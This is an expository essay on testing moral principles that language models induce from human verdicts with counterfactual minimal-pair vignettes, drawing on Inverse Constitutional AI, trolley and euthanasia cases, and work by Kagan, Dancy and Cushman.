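# Testing induced moral principles with counterfactual minimal-pair vignettes

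## Why a principle that fits past verdicts may not explain them

Researchers who study moral judgment often ask people to judge short written cases, called vignettes. A language model can now read a batch of these cases along with people's judgments and propose a general rule that fits them. The rule may be right about which acts people condemn but wrong about why they condemn them. To find out, a researcher can use counterfactual minimal-pair testing, which means changing only the feature that the rule names and checking whether the judgment changes.

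A *verdict* is a judgment of one case, such as "permissible" or a rating of how wrong an act is. The *judge* is the person, group or language model that gives the verdicts. An *induced principle* is a general moral rule that someone, usually a language model, proposes to account for a set of verdicts. The *target feature* is the feature of a case that matters according to the induced principle. A *rival feature* is another feature that accompanies the target feature in the original cases and could explain the same verdicts. A *minimal pair* is two versions of a case written to differ in only one feature. The *background* is everything the two versions share.

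Much of the work on inducing principles uses records of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Each case is a prompt with two candidate answers, and the verdict is the annotator's choice between them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a public collection of such choices. A user types a nonsense complaint about a "flurk" in a "glooben". In one answer, the chatbot apologizes for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, which is longer, it offers help, mentions the two puzzling words and asks for context. The annotator preferred the longer answer.

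The annotator wrote that the shorter answer came across as a little snarky and that the request for English seemed dismissive. These reasons concern tone, which the obvious guess at the principle, "Prefer the more detailed answer", misses. The preferred answer has both the target feature, detail, and its rival, a considerate tone. Bell and colleagues conclude that choices alone underdetermine principles, and they use annotators' written reasons to narrow down the candidates. This is sensible, but a written reason is the annotator's own account of the choice and could be mistaken. To test the principle with a minimal pair instead, someone would trim the longer answer, keep its tone, and ask the annotator to choose again.

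### Observing a feature and changing it

A file of past verdicts allows only observation. An analyst can sort the cases by whether they have some feature F and compare the verdicts in the two groups. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this comparison concerns P(V | F = 1), the probability of verdict V among cases that happen to have F. Intervening means putting F into a case deliberately, and the relevant probability is then P(V | do(F = 1)), the probability of V when someone sets F without changing the features that usually accompany it. The two probabilities can differ greatly. A falling barometer predicts a storm quite well, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain, because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather.

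Some philosophers base their account of causation on this contrast. Their manipulability theories treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* puts it. Earlier versions used the idea of a free human action. More recent ones use the idea of an intervention, and the entry covers two formulations, Pearl's and James Woodward's. Roughly, an intervention on F can affect the verdict only through F. An edit that adds F to a story but also makes the main character seem crueller does not meet that condition.

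### How Inverse Constitutional AI finds its principles

Constitutional AI is a training technique in which developers write down a list of principles, the constitution, and a language model uses it to give feedback on outputs. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this backwards. They start from a set of choices and look for the short list of principles that best enables a language model to reproduce them. Formally, they seek the constitution *c* that maximises

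agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*_M(*c*)), subject to |*c*| ≤ *n*,

where *p*ₒ stands for the original choices, *p*_M(*c*) for the choices that a model M makes when it follows *c*, and *n* for the number of principles allowed. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two sets of choices coincide. How the annotators arrived at their choices appears nowhere in the formula.

The procedure has five steps. In the generation step, a language model receives two texts, the annotator's choice between them, and instructions to explain why the annotator might have made that choice and to write rules of ten words or fewer that begin "Select the response that". Each candidate principle therefore starts as a guess about one choice. By default, each comparison goes through two such prompts, one of them worded to elicit rules about bad traits, because a single prompt tended to produce too narrow a range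 of rules.

Hundreds of these guessed principles have nearly the same meaning, so the program clusters them. An embedding model turns each principle into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Principles with similar meanings get nearby vectors, and a standard algorithm (k-means) groups those together. The program then subsamples by keeping one principle, chosen at random, from each cluster.

In the next step, called testing, the language model receives a pair of texts and several principles, and labels each principle as favouring text A, favouring text B or not applying. The program compares these labels with the annotators' original choices and counts how many were correct, incorrect or not relevant. The last step, filtering, removes principles that do not help to reproduce the choices and, by default, those that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct labels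 minus incorrect labels and keeps the top *n*.

The testing step scores agreement with the choices annotators already made about texts they already saw. Nobody edits an answer to add or remove the feature that a principle names, or asks annotators to choose again.

Testing principles for fit is still useful. When Findeis and colleagues skipped testing and filtering and drew principles at random from the clusters, agreement fell on every dataset they tried. On an artificial dataset designed to contradict the model's default preferences, it fell from 84.4% to 31.1%. They also checked that the method can recover planted rules. From 30 comparisons based on three arbitrary preferences (cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry ice cream), it produced constitutions that were often close to the originals. A model using these constitutions matched 86.7% of the choices, compared with 37.8%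 for a model with no constitution.

With real annotators, researchers have no planted rule to compare an induced principle with, but they can test the principle on held-out data. Findeis and colleagues did this with AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons with four annotators each. They reversed the majority choices so that the model could not simply rely on its default preferences. In the main experiment, they induced principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o reproduced 66.4% of the held-out choices with an induced constitution and 26.9% without one. A result like this rules out a principle that fits the first batch by luck, but it is much weaker evidence against a rival feature, because the held-out comparisons come from the same source. If detailed answers also tend to be the polite ones in one half of a dataset, they will tend to be the polite ones in the other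 half too.

Some principles fit people's choices but seem unlikely to be the reasons for them. One is to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to about 97% of comparisons in two large collections, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and matched the annotators' choices in 57.1% and 57.7% of those. It seems more likely that longer answers also tend to contain more of what people wanted than that people like padding. Another principle, to prefer "a definitive stance without nuance", matched 58.6% of the AlpacaEval choices to which it applied. Findeis and colleagues suggest that annotators may instead have been pushing back against chatbots that hedge too much.

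The paper acknowledges that it does not show causality and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Its software displays a warning to this effect each time it produces a constitution. The paper also argues that a good fit matters even without a causal claim. If a harmful principle reproduces the choices in a dataset, another model trained on that dataset may pick up the same harmful pattern, whatever the annotators had in mind. That is reason enough to look closer at the data before training on it, but it does not explain why the annotators chose as they did.

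### Different lists with the same score

Two years later a group that included Findeis returned to the method and looked harder at what its scores mean. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, separate three jobs that the original procedure tends to blur. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator works out which answer each principle favours, and an executor combines those votes into a final choice. They score single principles with two measures. *Coverage* is the fraction of comparisons to which a principle applies. *Accuracy* is the fraction of those covered comparisons on which the principle favours the answer that the human preferred. In symbols, if *v*ᵢ is the principle's vote on comparison *i* and *y*ᵢ is the human choice,

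coverage = #{*i* : *v*ᵢ ≠ N/A} / #{all *i*}

accuracy = #{*i* : *v*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ} / #{*i* : *v*ᵢ ≠ N/A}.

High accuracy means little when coverage is tiny. In one run, with the model DeepSeek v3.1 Chat on 520 AlpacaEval comparisons, the 30 selected principles had a median accuracy of 100% but a median coverage of 0.4%, or about two comparisons. Their mean accuracy fell from 88.0% to 59.4% on held-out data. Improving the principles also helped only a little. Clifford and colleagues refined the method to discard weak candidates early and rewrite marginal ones using examples where they fail. In a representative run, this raised coverage and, moderately, accuracy. Averaged over all runs, however, a language model following the refined lists matched 65.5% of held-out human choices, compared with 64.5% for the original lists.

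Two models induced different principles from the same data, the PRISM collection, which records the choices of a diverse group of annotators in conversations with chatbots. DeepSeek v3.1 Chat's principles were about understanding the user's concern, attending to relationships and staying true to a character's traits. GPT-4o-mini's were about inviting the user to elaborate, avoiding repetition and giving practical advice on cash flow or maintenance. Yet the two lists did almost equally well on held-out comparisons, reproducing 65.7% and 66.0% of the human choices. Someone who saw only one list and its score could easily have taken it for an account of what PRISM annotators care about.

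Clifford and colleagues chose this pair of runs for its close scores, so the pair shows that such a match can happen but not how often. The two-thirds agreement may also come partly from the language model that read the list and made the final choice in both runs. A model has its own preferences about chatbot answers, and Clifford and colleagues point out that it can use them to fill the gaps in a vague list. That possibility makes the score an even poorer guide to the annotators' reasons.

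One experiment compared two ways of applying the same list of principles. In the first, a language model read all the principles and picked an answer. The second was a majority vote in which each applicable principle counted once. The two methods agreed on 73.4% of held-out comparisons, averaged over three datasets and six models, where chance agreement would be 50%. The same principles therefore led to opposite choices in roughly one comparison in four, because a bare list doesn't specify which principle gives way when two conflict. Refinement raised the agreement to 78.4%.

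Models can agree that a principle applies but disagree about which answer it favours. For the original lists, two models that both judged a principle applicable agreed on the favoured answer 72.2% of the time. A model that repeated the exercise agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from inconsistency and some from different readings of the same sentence. In any test of an induced principle, with or without edited cases, a failed prediction may therefore reflect either a flaw in the principle or the reader's interpretation of it, unless the wording makes clear what the principle predicts.

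### Changing the principle and keeping the case

One check in this literature changes the instruction and observes the outcome. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study how to choose principles for a constitution. They tested whether their evaluator, the small model Llama-3-8B, picks answers in line with the principle in its prompt. They wrote 50 examples aimed at 10 principles. Each example had a user's question, an answer that fits the principle and an answer that does not. They ran every example twice, with the expected answer once as option A and once as option B. Over these 100 prompts, the model picked the expected answer 90.0% of the time.

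Then they paired each question with the nine principles it had not been written for, which made 900 prompts. The model still picked the expected answer 77.1% of the time, only 12.9 percentage points less often than with the original principle. Kyrychenko and colleagues explain that the principles mostly applied to the other questions too. For example, an answer that respects a user's privacy may also be the kinder or more honest one. That is plausible, and if so, the problem of rival features recurs even in examples that people wrote by hand to isolate one principle each. The expected answers may also simply have been better, in which case Llama-3-8B might have favoured them with no principle in the prompt. Running the model without a principle would help to distinguish these explanations.

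An evaluator matched the expected choice 77.1% of the time under the wrong principle, so a high match rate is not enough to show that a principle is right. In the same work, Kyrychenko and colleagues had Llama-3-8B apply 185 principles to 1,800 conversations and recorded how often each led to the answer that people had preferred. The rates fell in a narrow range, from 51.1% to 62.5%. "Close Caregiving" ranked highest and "Prioritize Loved Ones" was not far behind, although few annotators are likely to have been thinking about their loved ones when they compared chatbot answers.

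The check involves an intervention, which shows that the instruction in the prompt has a modest effect on which answer the evaluator picks. It doesn't show whether a feature of a case affects a judge's verdict, because testing that requires changing the case.

### Eight cases that cannot decide

Suppose a group of judges has read eight cases in which an agent acts to save several people. In some, the agent uses a person as a means, for instance by using the person's body to block a runaway trolley, and also touches that person. In the others the agent does neither, so no case has one feature without the other. On average, 85% of judges permit the act when both features are absent and 30% when both are present.

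A language model reads the cases and the verdicts and proposes the principle "Do not use people as means", which sounds right and has a long history in moral philosophy. "Do not harm by contact" fits the verdicts equally well. Both principles apply to the same cases, so they have the same coverage. Both forbid the act in those cases, where 70% of judges refuse to permit it, so they also have the same accuracy. If an analyst assumes that an act is permitted when a principle doesn't apply, both principles match 85% of the verdicts in the remaining cases.

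A little algebra shows why more analysis will not help. Let *M* equal 1 when the agent uses someone as a means and 0 otherwise, and let *C* do the same for contact. Suppose the percentage of judges who permit the act is

85 + *bM* + *cC*,

where *b* is the effect of using someone as a means and *c* is the effect of contact. In the cases with both features this has to come to 30, so *b* + *c* = −55. The data contain no other information about *b* and *c*. With *b* = −55 and *c* = 0, contact is irrelevant and the model's principle names the feature that matters. With *b* = 0 and *c* = −55 it is the other way round. A split of −20 and −35 fits just as well, and so do infinitely many others. Statisticians call this perfect collinearity: since *M* and *C* take the same value in every case, no calculation on the eight cases can divide the 55 points between them.

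Separating the two principles takes new verdicts on cases that the set lacks, in which the agent uses someone without touching him or touches someone without using him. Recruiting ten thousand more judges would make the 85 and the 30 more precise but would not show which principle explains them. Holding back two of the cases would not help either, because the features go together in those as well. A second language model asked which principle is the better explanation would no doubt choose one, but it could not base its choice on the verdicts. It would have to rely on how the two principles sound, or on what its training data contain about trolleys.

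## What a difference within one pair does and does not imply

The eight cases leave out two kinds of rescue that are easy to write. In one, the agent opens a trapdoor by remote control and drops a bystander into the trolley's path, using him as a means without touching him. In the other, the agent pushes past a bystander to reach the brake, and the bystander falls to his death. This involves contact, but the bystander's body plays no part in the rescue. Each new case needs a partner to complete a minimal pair. If fewer judges permit the version with the feature under test, it is natural to conclude that the feature made the difference.

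John Stuart Mill described this reasoning in *A System of Logic* (1843) and named it the method of difference. Suppose a phenomenon occurs in one case but not in another, and the two cases share every circumstance except one, which is present only where the phenomenon occurs. That circumstance is then an effect of the phenomenon, its cause, or an indispensable part of its cause. Mill's example is a man shot through the heart. He was fully alive a moment earlier, and nothing about his situation had changed except the wound.

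A difference within one pair shows that the changed detail is part of the cause, but other parts may be present in both versions. When someone strikes one of two identical matches in air, only the struck match lights. The comparison shows that striking makes a difference in air. It doesn't show that striking would light a match in a vacuum, because both matches had oxygen around them.

### Rachels's two bathtubs

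Moral philosophers apply the method to invented cases. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) asked whether killing is in itself worse than letting someone die. In December 1973 the American Medical Association had adopted a statement that condemned mercy killing but let patients and their families stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. Rachels thought most doctors accepted the distinction behind this policy, and he wanted to show that the distinction has no moral importance of its own.

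Rachels describes two men, each of whom will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. Smith creeps into the bathroom while the child is in the bath, drowns him and makes it look like an accident. Jones creeps in with the same plan, but as he enters, the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the child's head back under, but he doesn't need to, and he watches him drown. Rachels says the cases must be exactly alike apart from the difference between killing and letting die, since otherwise nobody could be confident that this difference explained a difference in our assessments. He thinks Jones plainly behaved no better than Smith, and that it would be no defense for Jones to say he only let the child die.

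Rachels also traces the common belief that killing is worse than letting die to a rival feature, motive. Most killings people read about in newspapers are murders with ugly motives, whereas most people they hear of who let someone die are doctors acting out of mercy. Because motive and method usually go together, people attribute to the method a moral difference that comes from the motive. The bathtub cases remove this confound by holding the motive fixed.

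### Mattering morally and moving a verdict

Rachels argues that the difference between killing and letting die does not itself matter morally, and his evidence is the reader's verdict on Smith and Jones. An experimenter who gave the same two stories to a hundred people and compared their ratings would instead learn whether the difference affected those people's verdicts. People can respond to a difference that doesn't matter morally, or fail to respond to one that does.

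Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, reports a classroom example, based on a case by the philosopher Peter Unger, in which students' judgements of one option differed depending on which other options were available. A runaway trolley is heading for six people. Someone could do nothing, divert it towards three people, stop it with a second trolley that has two people aboard, or stop it by steering a large man on motorised roller skates into its path. Norcross gave this case to a random half of each of several classes, and between 75% and 85% said that using the large man was at least permissible. The other half considered a version in which the only choices were to do nothing or use the man. In all but one class, between 65% and 75% of them said that doing nothing was the only permissible choice.

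Yet every student said that the two extra options made no moral difference. These were informal polls, but the gap is large. A minimal pair built around the extra options would correctly show that they affect verdicts, but not that they affect what is permissible. A feature could also matter a great deal morally and leave verdicts unchanged because the judges had overlooked it or were prejudiced. The tests described here support only conclusions about what changes a judge's verdict. An induced principle that passes them describes the judges' verdicts but does not show that those verdicts are right.

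Rachels's own pair may also differ in more than he intended, because the two men had different options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Scott Hill's objection that Jones could kill his cousin or merely let him die, while Smith had no chance to merely let him die. Hill adds a case in which a man finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him anyway. Hill judges this man worse than both Smith and Jones, and thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

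### Completing the example

Suppose that in the new trolley rescues, 75% of judges permit the act when the agent uses someone as a means without touching anyone, and 60% permit it when he touches someone without using anyone as a means. The other two figures come from the original cases. All four are invented, though psychologists have tested both distinctions on real people.

| | No contact | Contact | Effect of contact |
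|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody used as a means | 85% | 60% | −25 points |
| Someone used as a means | 75% | 30% | −45 points |
| Effect of using someone as a means | −10 points | −30 points | Interaction: −20 points |

Using someone as a means lowers permission by 10 points when there is no contact and by 30 when there is. Contact lowers it by 25 points when the agent uses nobody as a means and by 45 when he uses someone. The effect of each feature depends on whether the other is present, which is called an *interaction*. Its size is a feature's effect when the other is present minus its effect when the other is absent. For means it is −30 − (−10) = −20 points, and for contact it is −45 − (−25) = −20 points.

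With *M* and *C* equal to 1 when the agent uses someone as a means and when he touches someone, the percentage of judges who permit the act is

85 − 10*M* − 25*C* − 20*MC*.

The last term applies only when both features are present. Leaving it out of the earlier formula for the eight cases meant assuming, without evidence, that the features do not interact. The original 55-point gap consists of 10 points for means alone, 25 for contact alone and 20 that appear only when the two occur together.

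Those 20 points do not belong to either feature alone. If a researcher starts with neither feature and adds means first, 10 points appear to come from means and 45 from contact. If she adds contact first, 25 appear to come from contact and 30 from means. Averaging the two orders gives 20 for means and 35 for contact. Such averages, known in factorial surveys as average marginal component effects, are convenient summaries, but here using someone as a means lowers permission by 10 points without contact and 30 with it, never by 20. The average also depends on the mix of backgrounds. If nine cases in ten involved contact, the average effect of means would be 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28 points.

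Fewer judges permit the act when it uses someone as a means, with or without contact. But the language model's proposed principle, "Do not use people as means", still explains the original verdicts poorly, because three-quarters of the judges permit the act it forbids when there is no contact. The rival principle, "Do not harm by contact", does only a little better, since 60% permit the act when contact is the only feature present. A majority refuses permission only when the agent both uses and touches someone, whereas each principle forbids the act when just one of these features is present.

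### From one background to the next

A researcher who had written only one of these pairs would have reported an effect of either 10 or 30 points, without knowing that the other pair gave a different result. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether the same problem undermines Rachels's argument.

Rachels reasons that if the bare difference between killing and letting die makes Smith no worse than Jones in the bathroom cases, it also makes no moral difference when a doctor acts out of mercy. Kagan (1988) criticized this kind of inference in *The additive fallacy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that it relies on the idea that a morally relevant factor will make a difference in every pair of cases where it alone varies. That idea in turn relies on what he calls the additive assumption, that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate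 good and bad contributions of its features. If so, each feature contributes the same amount everywhere, and one well-made pair is enough to measure that contribution.

Kagan asks why moral features should add rather than multiply. If they multiply, changing one makes no difference when another is zero, even if the same change matters a great deal in other cases. He also points out that someone could construct another pair, as well matched as Rachels's, in which the killing seems far worse than the letting die. The same reasoning would then prove both that killing is worse than letting die and that it is not.

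A researcher can check additivity for verdicts, as opposed to moral truth. If the effects in the trolley example added up, 50% of judges would permit the act with both features, since 85 − 10 − 25 = 50. If the effects multiplied, using someone as a means would cut permission to 75/85 of its level, contact would cut it to 60/85, and about 53% would permit the act with both. The actual figure is 30%, so neither rule fits, which a researcher could not have learned from a single pair.

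Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks that additivity itself is unobjectionable if properly defined. He considers a view associated with Kant, on which happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when that person is vicious. Simple addition cannot reproduce this view, because happiness would have to contribute the same amount to both lives. Brown replies that simple addition counts twice whatever two parts have in common. He defines a version that avoids this double-counting and is compatible with the Kantian view, because making a virtuous person happy then replaces a different part of the whole than making a vicious person happy does.

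One can treat the trolley figures similarly by counting "means and contact together" as a further feature worth −20 points, which makes the sum correct in all four cases. The formula above does this, and it is a valid way to account for the figures. But it doesn't justify assuming that an effect measured in one background will be the same in another, and the inference from the bathroom to the hospital depends on that assumption.

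Frances Kamm, quoted by Norcross, defends a principle of contextual interaction, which holds that "A property can behave differently in one context than in another." Norcross explains that this goes beyond one factor outweighing another. A factor's own influence can vary from one pair to another, even when the two cases in each pair are otherwise equal. For example, killing might be worse than letting die among doctors who act out of mercy, but no worse among men who want to inherit.

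Norcross is unimpressed by this objection because it can be raised against any matched pair, since the two cases always share countless features that could have been different. Smith and Jones are both in bathrooms, for example, but it would be ridiculous to conclude that Rachels's argument applies only to deaths in bathrooms. Norcross accepts that motive is a more plausible candidate than location, but he thinks that anyone who says the distinction matters in one setting and not in another should explain why. Some philosophers have tried to do so. For example, *The Moral Distinction Between Killing and Letting Die in Medical Cases* (Asscher, 2008) offers an account of why the distinction holds in some medical cases and fails in others.

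The demand for an explanation is reasonable in an argument about what is right, but it has less force in a study of what changes people's verdicts, because a researcher can measure an interaction before anyone understands it. In the trolley example, the effect of means is three times as large with contact as without it, whatever the reason. Norcross's point is more useful for deciding which backgrounds to try, since no experimenter can vary everything and it makes sense to vary the motive before a detail like the plumbing.

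Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kamm. He defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, begins with an example about belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if I believe I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue. He holds that moral reasons work the same way. For example, it may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but that is hardly a reason to do it.

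Philosophers in this debate name several ways a background can alter a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates them with a funny remark. An audience that will appreciate the remark *enables* its humour to be a reason for making it. A gloomy mood that needs lifting *intensifies* the reason. If the remark is also offensive, this may *defeat* the reason, so that the humour no longer counts in favour of making it. In the trolley example, contact is something like an intensifier because it increases the effect of using someone, although it also lowers permission by itself.

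These views place different limits on what one pair can show. If Kagan is right, a feature that does not change the verdict in one pair could still matter in another. Under Kamm's principle, an effect of 30 points in one setting could be 10 points or zero in the next. On Dancy's view, a feature that makes judges harsher in one story might even make them more lenient in another.

Dancy rejects measuring a feature's effect against a background in which nothing else matters, because some features may be reasons only when other features are too. He compares the exercise to judging a footballer's contribution by imagining the match with no other players on the field. The trolley case with neither means nor contact doesn't provide such a background anyway, since it still involves several people to save and someone who may die.

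A more modest reply is to state the background along with the result. One pair can support the claim "In these rescues, when the agent also touches the victim, using the victim as a means lowers permission by 30 points", if the edit changed only the intended feature. The other reply is to repeat the pair in several backgrounds where there is reason to expect a different effect. This is compatible with Dancy's own view that a feature's importance in one case is a good reason to check whether it matters in the next, though never a guarantee that it does.

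If the effect varies, the researcher can add a condition to the principle. Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, do this when they amend "keep your promises" to exclude promises to do something immoral and promises made under duress. Dancy complains that the list of exceptions has no obvious end. He also thinks such amendments confuse a reason with the circumstances that allow it to be a reason, because the absence of duress does not itself count in favour of keeping a promise. This may be a serious objection in moral theory, but it hardly affects a principle meant to specify when verdicts change. Holism does not rule out such principles either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the generalists' reply that the ways backgrounds alter reasons may follow a pattern that someone could write down.

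### When the verdict stays put

Suppose a judge adds up points of wrongness and calls an act wrong if the total is 3 or more. A landlord lies to his tenant about a leak and also reads her letters. The judge gives 3 points for each, so the total is 6 and the verdict is "wrong". If an experimenter removes the lie from the vignette, the total falls to 3 and the verdict stays the same. The same happens if she restores the lie and removes the reading of the letters. Neither minimal pair shows an effect on the verdict, even though the judge counted both the lie and the reading of the letters in reaching it.

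Yet the lie and reading the letters were each enough to produce the verdict. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. To detect it, the experimenter has to remove both features, which brings the total to 0, or start from a story with neither and add one. Adding either one raises the total from 0 to 3 and changes the verdict.

Attempts to define doing harm face a similar problem. One proposal is that an agent does harm, as opposed to allowing it, if the harm would not have happened without him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample by Frances Howard-Snyder, in which an SS officer, Franz, tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. Franz's absence would not have changed the outcome, but he obviously killed the victim.

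If the judge instead required 5 points before calling an act wrong, removing either the lie or the letters would change the verdict, but adding just one of them to an innocent story would not. The majority in the trolley example judges this way, permitting the act when it involves only using someone as a means or only contact, and rejecting it when it involves both. Two experimenters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same judges if one only adds features to harmless cases and the other only removes them from terrible ones.

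Asking the landlord's judge for a rating would have revealed more than asking for a verdict. The total fell from 6 points to 3, which is a large drop, but the verdict was "wrong" both times. Yes-or-no verdicts are especially likely to miss weak features. If the tenant's illness adds 1 point, the total rises from 6 to 7 and the verdict stays the same. Pooling many judges helps somewhat, because their thresholds probably differ and a small shift will change a few of their verdicts. But if every judge's total is far from the threshold, the percentage who answer "wrong" will not change either.

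Ratings can also fail to show a difference between two acts. Jones, who watches a child drown for an inheritance, may already be at the top of the scale, which leaves no room for Smith to score worse. A judge might also rate an act only by its worst feature. The landlord would then get 3 points for lying, 3 for reading the letters, and 3 for doing both.

A pair can fail to reveal a moral distinction because the question put to readers is the wrong one. Warren Quinn's reply to Rachels, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns how much it takes to justify an act. Two acts with no justification can be equally bad even if one would have been much easier to justify. Quinn compares police officers with ordinary citizens. The right to keep the police out of one's home is easier to override than the right to keep other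 people out, but an unjustified break-in by the police is no less bad. Readers of Rachels's pair judge how badly two men behaved when neither had any justification, so on Quinn's view the pair is a poor test of the distinction.

Kamm suggests asking instead whether it would be permissible to kill either man if doing so would bring the child back to life. She claims that it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Many people will not share that intuition, and Norcross says that almost nobody he has asked shares several of her other intuitions. An experimenter could still test her suggestion. If judges rate Smith and Jones equally wicked but differ over what others may do to them, the change from killing to letting die has affected a judgment that the first question did not measure.

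### One judge and the average

The percentages in the trolley example describe a group, so they don't show how many individual judges changed their verdicts. When permission falls from 85% to 75%, at least 10% of the judges turned against the act. As many as 25% could have done so, if the 15% who had refused permission before now gave it. In that case, 40% of the judges would have changed their verdicts, although the net change would still be 10 points.

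With ratings, an edit can affect every judge without changing the average. Suppose four judges all rate an act 4 out of 7 for wrongness, and after an edit two of them rate it 2 and the other two rate it 6. The mean is still 4. *Explaining Variance; Or, Stuck in a Moment We Can't Get Out Of* (Braumoeller, 2006) makes the general point that some causes change the spread of outcomes without changing the mean, while political scientists mostly look for causes by measuring changes in the mean.

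Very different groups of judges can produce the same four trolley figures. If we assume for simplicity that neither feature ever makes a judge more lenient, each judge follows one of six rules. The two groups below give exactly the same percentages in every case.

| When the judge refuses permission | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 15% | 15% |
| Whenever the agent uses someone as a means, regardless of contact | 10% | 0% |
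| Whenever the agent touches someone, regardless of means | 25% | 15% |
| Whenever at least one of the features is present | 0% | 10% |
| Only when both features are present | 20% | 30% |
| Never | 30% | 30% |

In group A, one judge in ten follows the rule that the language model proposed, and the 20-point interaction comes from judges who object only when both features are present. In group B, no judge follows that rule. The 10-point effect of means without contact comes from the 10% of judges who object to either feature, and adding the second feature doesn't change their verdicts. These judges lower the interaction by 10 points, while the 30% who object only to the combination raise it by 30, so the interaction is again 20 points. Average effects therefore cannot show whether an induced principle describes how any individual judge decides.

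A researcher could give every judge all four versions, but people remember what they have just read. When Norcross asked his students first about diverting a trolley, more than 95% allowed it, and about 85% then rejected killing a healthy man to give his organs to five patients. When he reversed the order, an even larger majority rejected the transplant and a much smaller majority allowed the diversion. A language model can judge each version in a separate session with no memory of the others. But it may still give different answers to an identical case, as Clifford and colleagues found when a model repeated its labelling. A researcher therefore can't conclude much from one changed verdict by one judge without knowing the *noise floor*, which is how often that judge's verdict changes when the case stays the same.

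## Experiments on people with hand-written pairs

Psychologists have tested both distinctions from the invented trolley example on people. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) examined three principles. The action principle holds that causing harm is worse than letting the same harm happen. The intention principle holds that harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than harm merely foreseen as a side effect. The contact principle holds that harm is worse when the agent touches the victim. For each principle, the researchers wrote six pairs of stories that differed in the relevant feature and were otherwise as alike as possible.

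The participants were volunteers who visited the Moral Sense Test website. Each rated 30 test stories and two controls on a scale where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. The researchers dropped anyone who answered a story in under four seconds, and anyone who thought it permissible to kill five people, or let them die, when there was an alternative with no drawbacks. That left 332 people with an average age of 37, a quarter of whom had some formal education in moral philosophy.

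One of the stories belongs to three pairs. A boxcar is rolling towards five people, and Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into its path. The man's body slows the boxcar and the five survive. In the contact pair, Frank pushes the man off the footbridge instead. In the action pair, Jeff does not pull a lever that would have kept the man from falling. In the intention pair, Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it.

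On average, people rated Evan's act 0.70 points less permissible than Jeff's omission and 0.50 points less permissible than what Dennis did. They rated Frank's push 1.07 points less permissible than Evan's act. Of the 18 pairs, 17 showed a statistically significant difference in the predicted direction. The exception was a contact pair called Rubble, with a difference of 0.10.

| Principle | Smallest difference | Largest difference | Average of six pairs | Justifications that could explain the ratings |
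|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.26 | 1.69 | 0.89 | 81% |
| Intention | 0.24 | 1.12 | 0.46 | 32% |
| Contact | 0.10 | 1.07 | 0.47 | 60% |

Changing each of these features shifts the average verdict in some stories. The size of the shift varies greatly between stories. Changing an omission to an action made over six times as much difference in the Pond pair as in the Switch pair. Six stories per principle is a reasonable start, but the same people wrote them all, and every story involves trading some lives for others, so they give little idea of how contact or intention would affect verdicts about lying or breaking a promise.

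### Principles that people follow but do not state

After the ratings, Cushman and colleagues showed participants up to five of the pairs again. The two stories appeared side by side, with a reminder of which one the participant had rated more permissible, and the participant had to explain why they had rated them differently. The researchers asked only about ratings that fitted the principle under test. They counted a justification as sufficient if it mentioned a factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings, even if it was not the difference they had in mind. Of the sufficient justifications, 95% relied on the target principle.

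The last column of the table shows that most justifications in the action pairs were sufficient, while most in the intention pairs were not. These are shares of 526 justifications, not of people. In the intention pairs, 22% of justifications expressed uncertainty about how to explain the ratings, and another 17% denied any moral difference between the stories. People also said they had clicked by mistake, or assumed facts that the story ruled out, such as that the victim would escape harm.

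Some of those excuses could have been true, but honest mistakes should have been about equally common whichever principle a pair tested. Cushman and colleagues found that such excuses followed 9% of all the intention pairs that people had judged and 5% of the action pairs. They conclude that people made up some of the excuses on the spot because they could not justify their judgments. The gap between the principles remained after the researchers allowed for the size of the rating differences, so the difficulty of explaining small differences does not fully account for it.

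People may be unable to state the principle their verdicts follow because they never applied it as a rule. Cushman and Young (2011) found that these distinctions also affect non-moral judgments. The difference between acting and failing to act mainly changes how far people think the agent caused the harm, and the difference between means and side effect changes how far they think he intended it. These judgments then affect the moral verdict. On this account, a person doesn't need a rule about means and side effects to rate Evan and Dennis as the intention principle predicts. It is enough that she sees Evan as killing more intentionally than Dennis and condemns intentional killing. If she has never noticed what made one death look more intentional than the other, she will have trouble explaining why she rated them differently.

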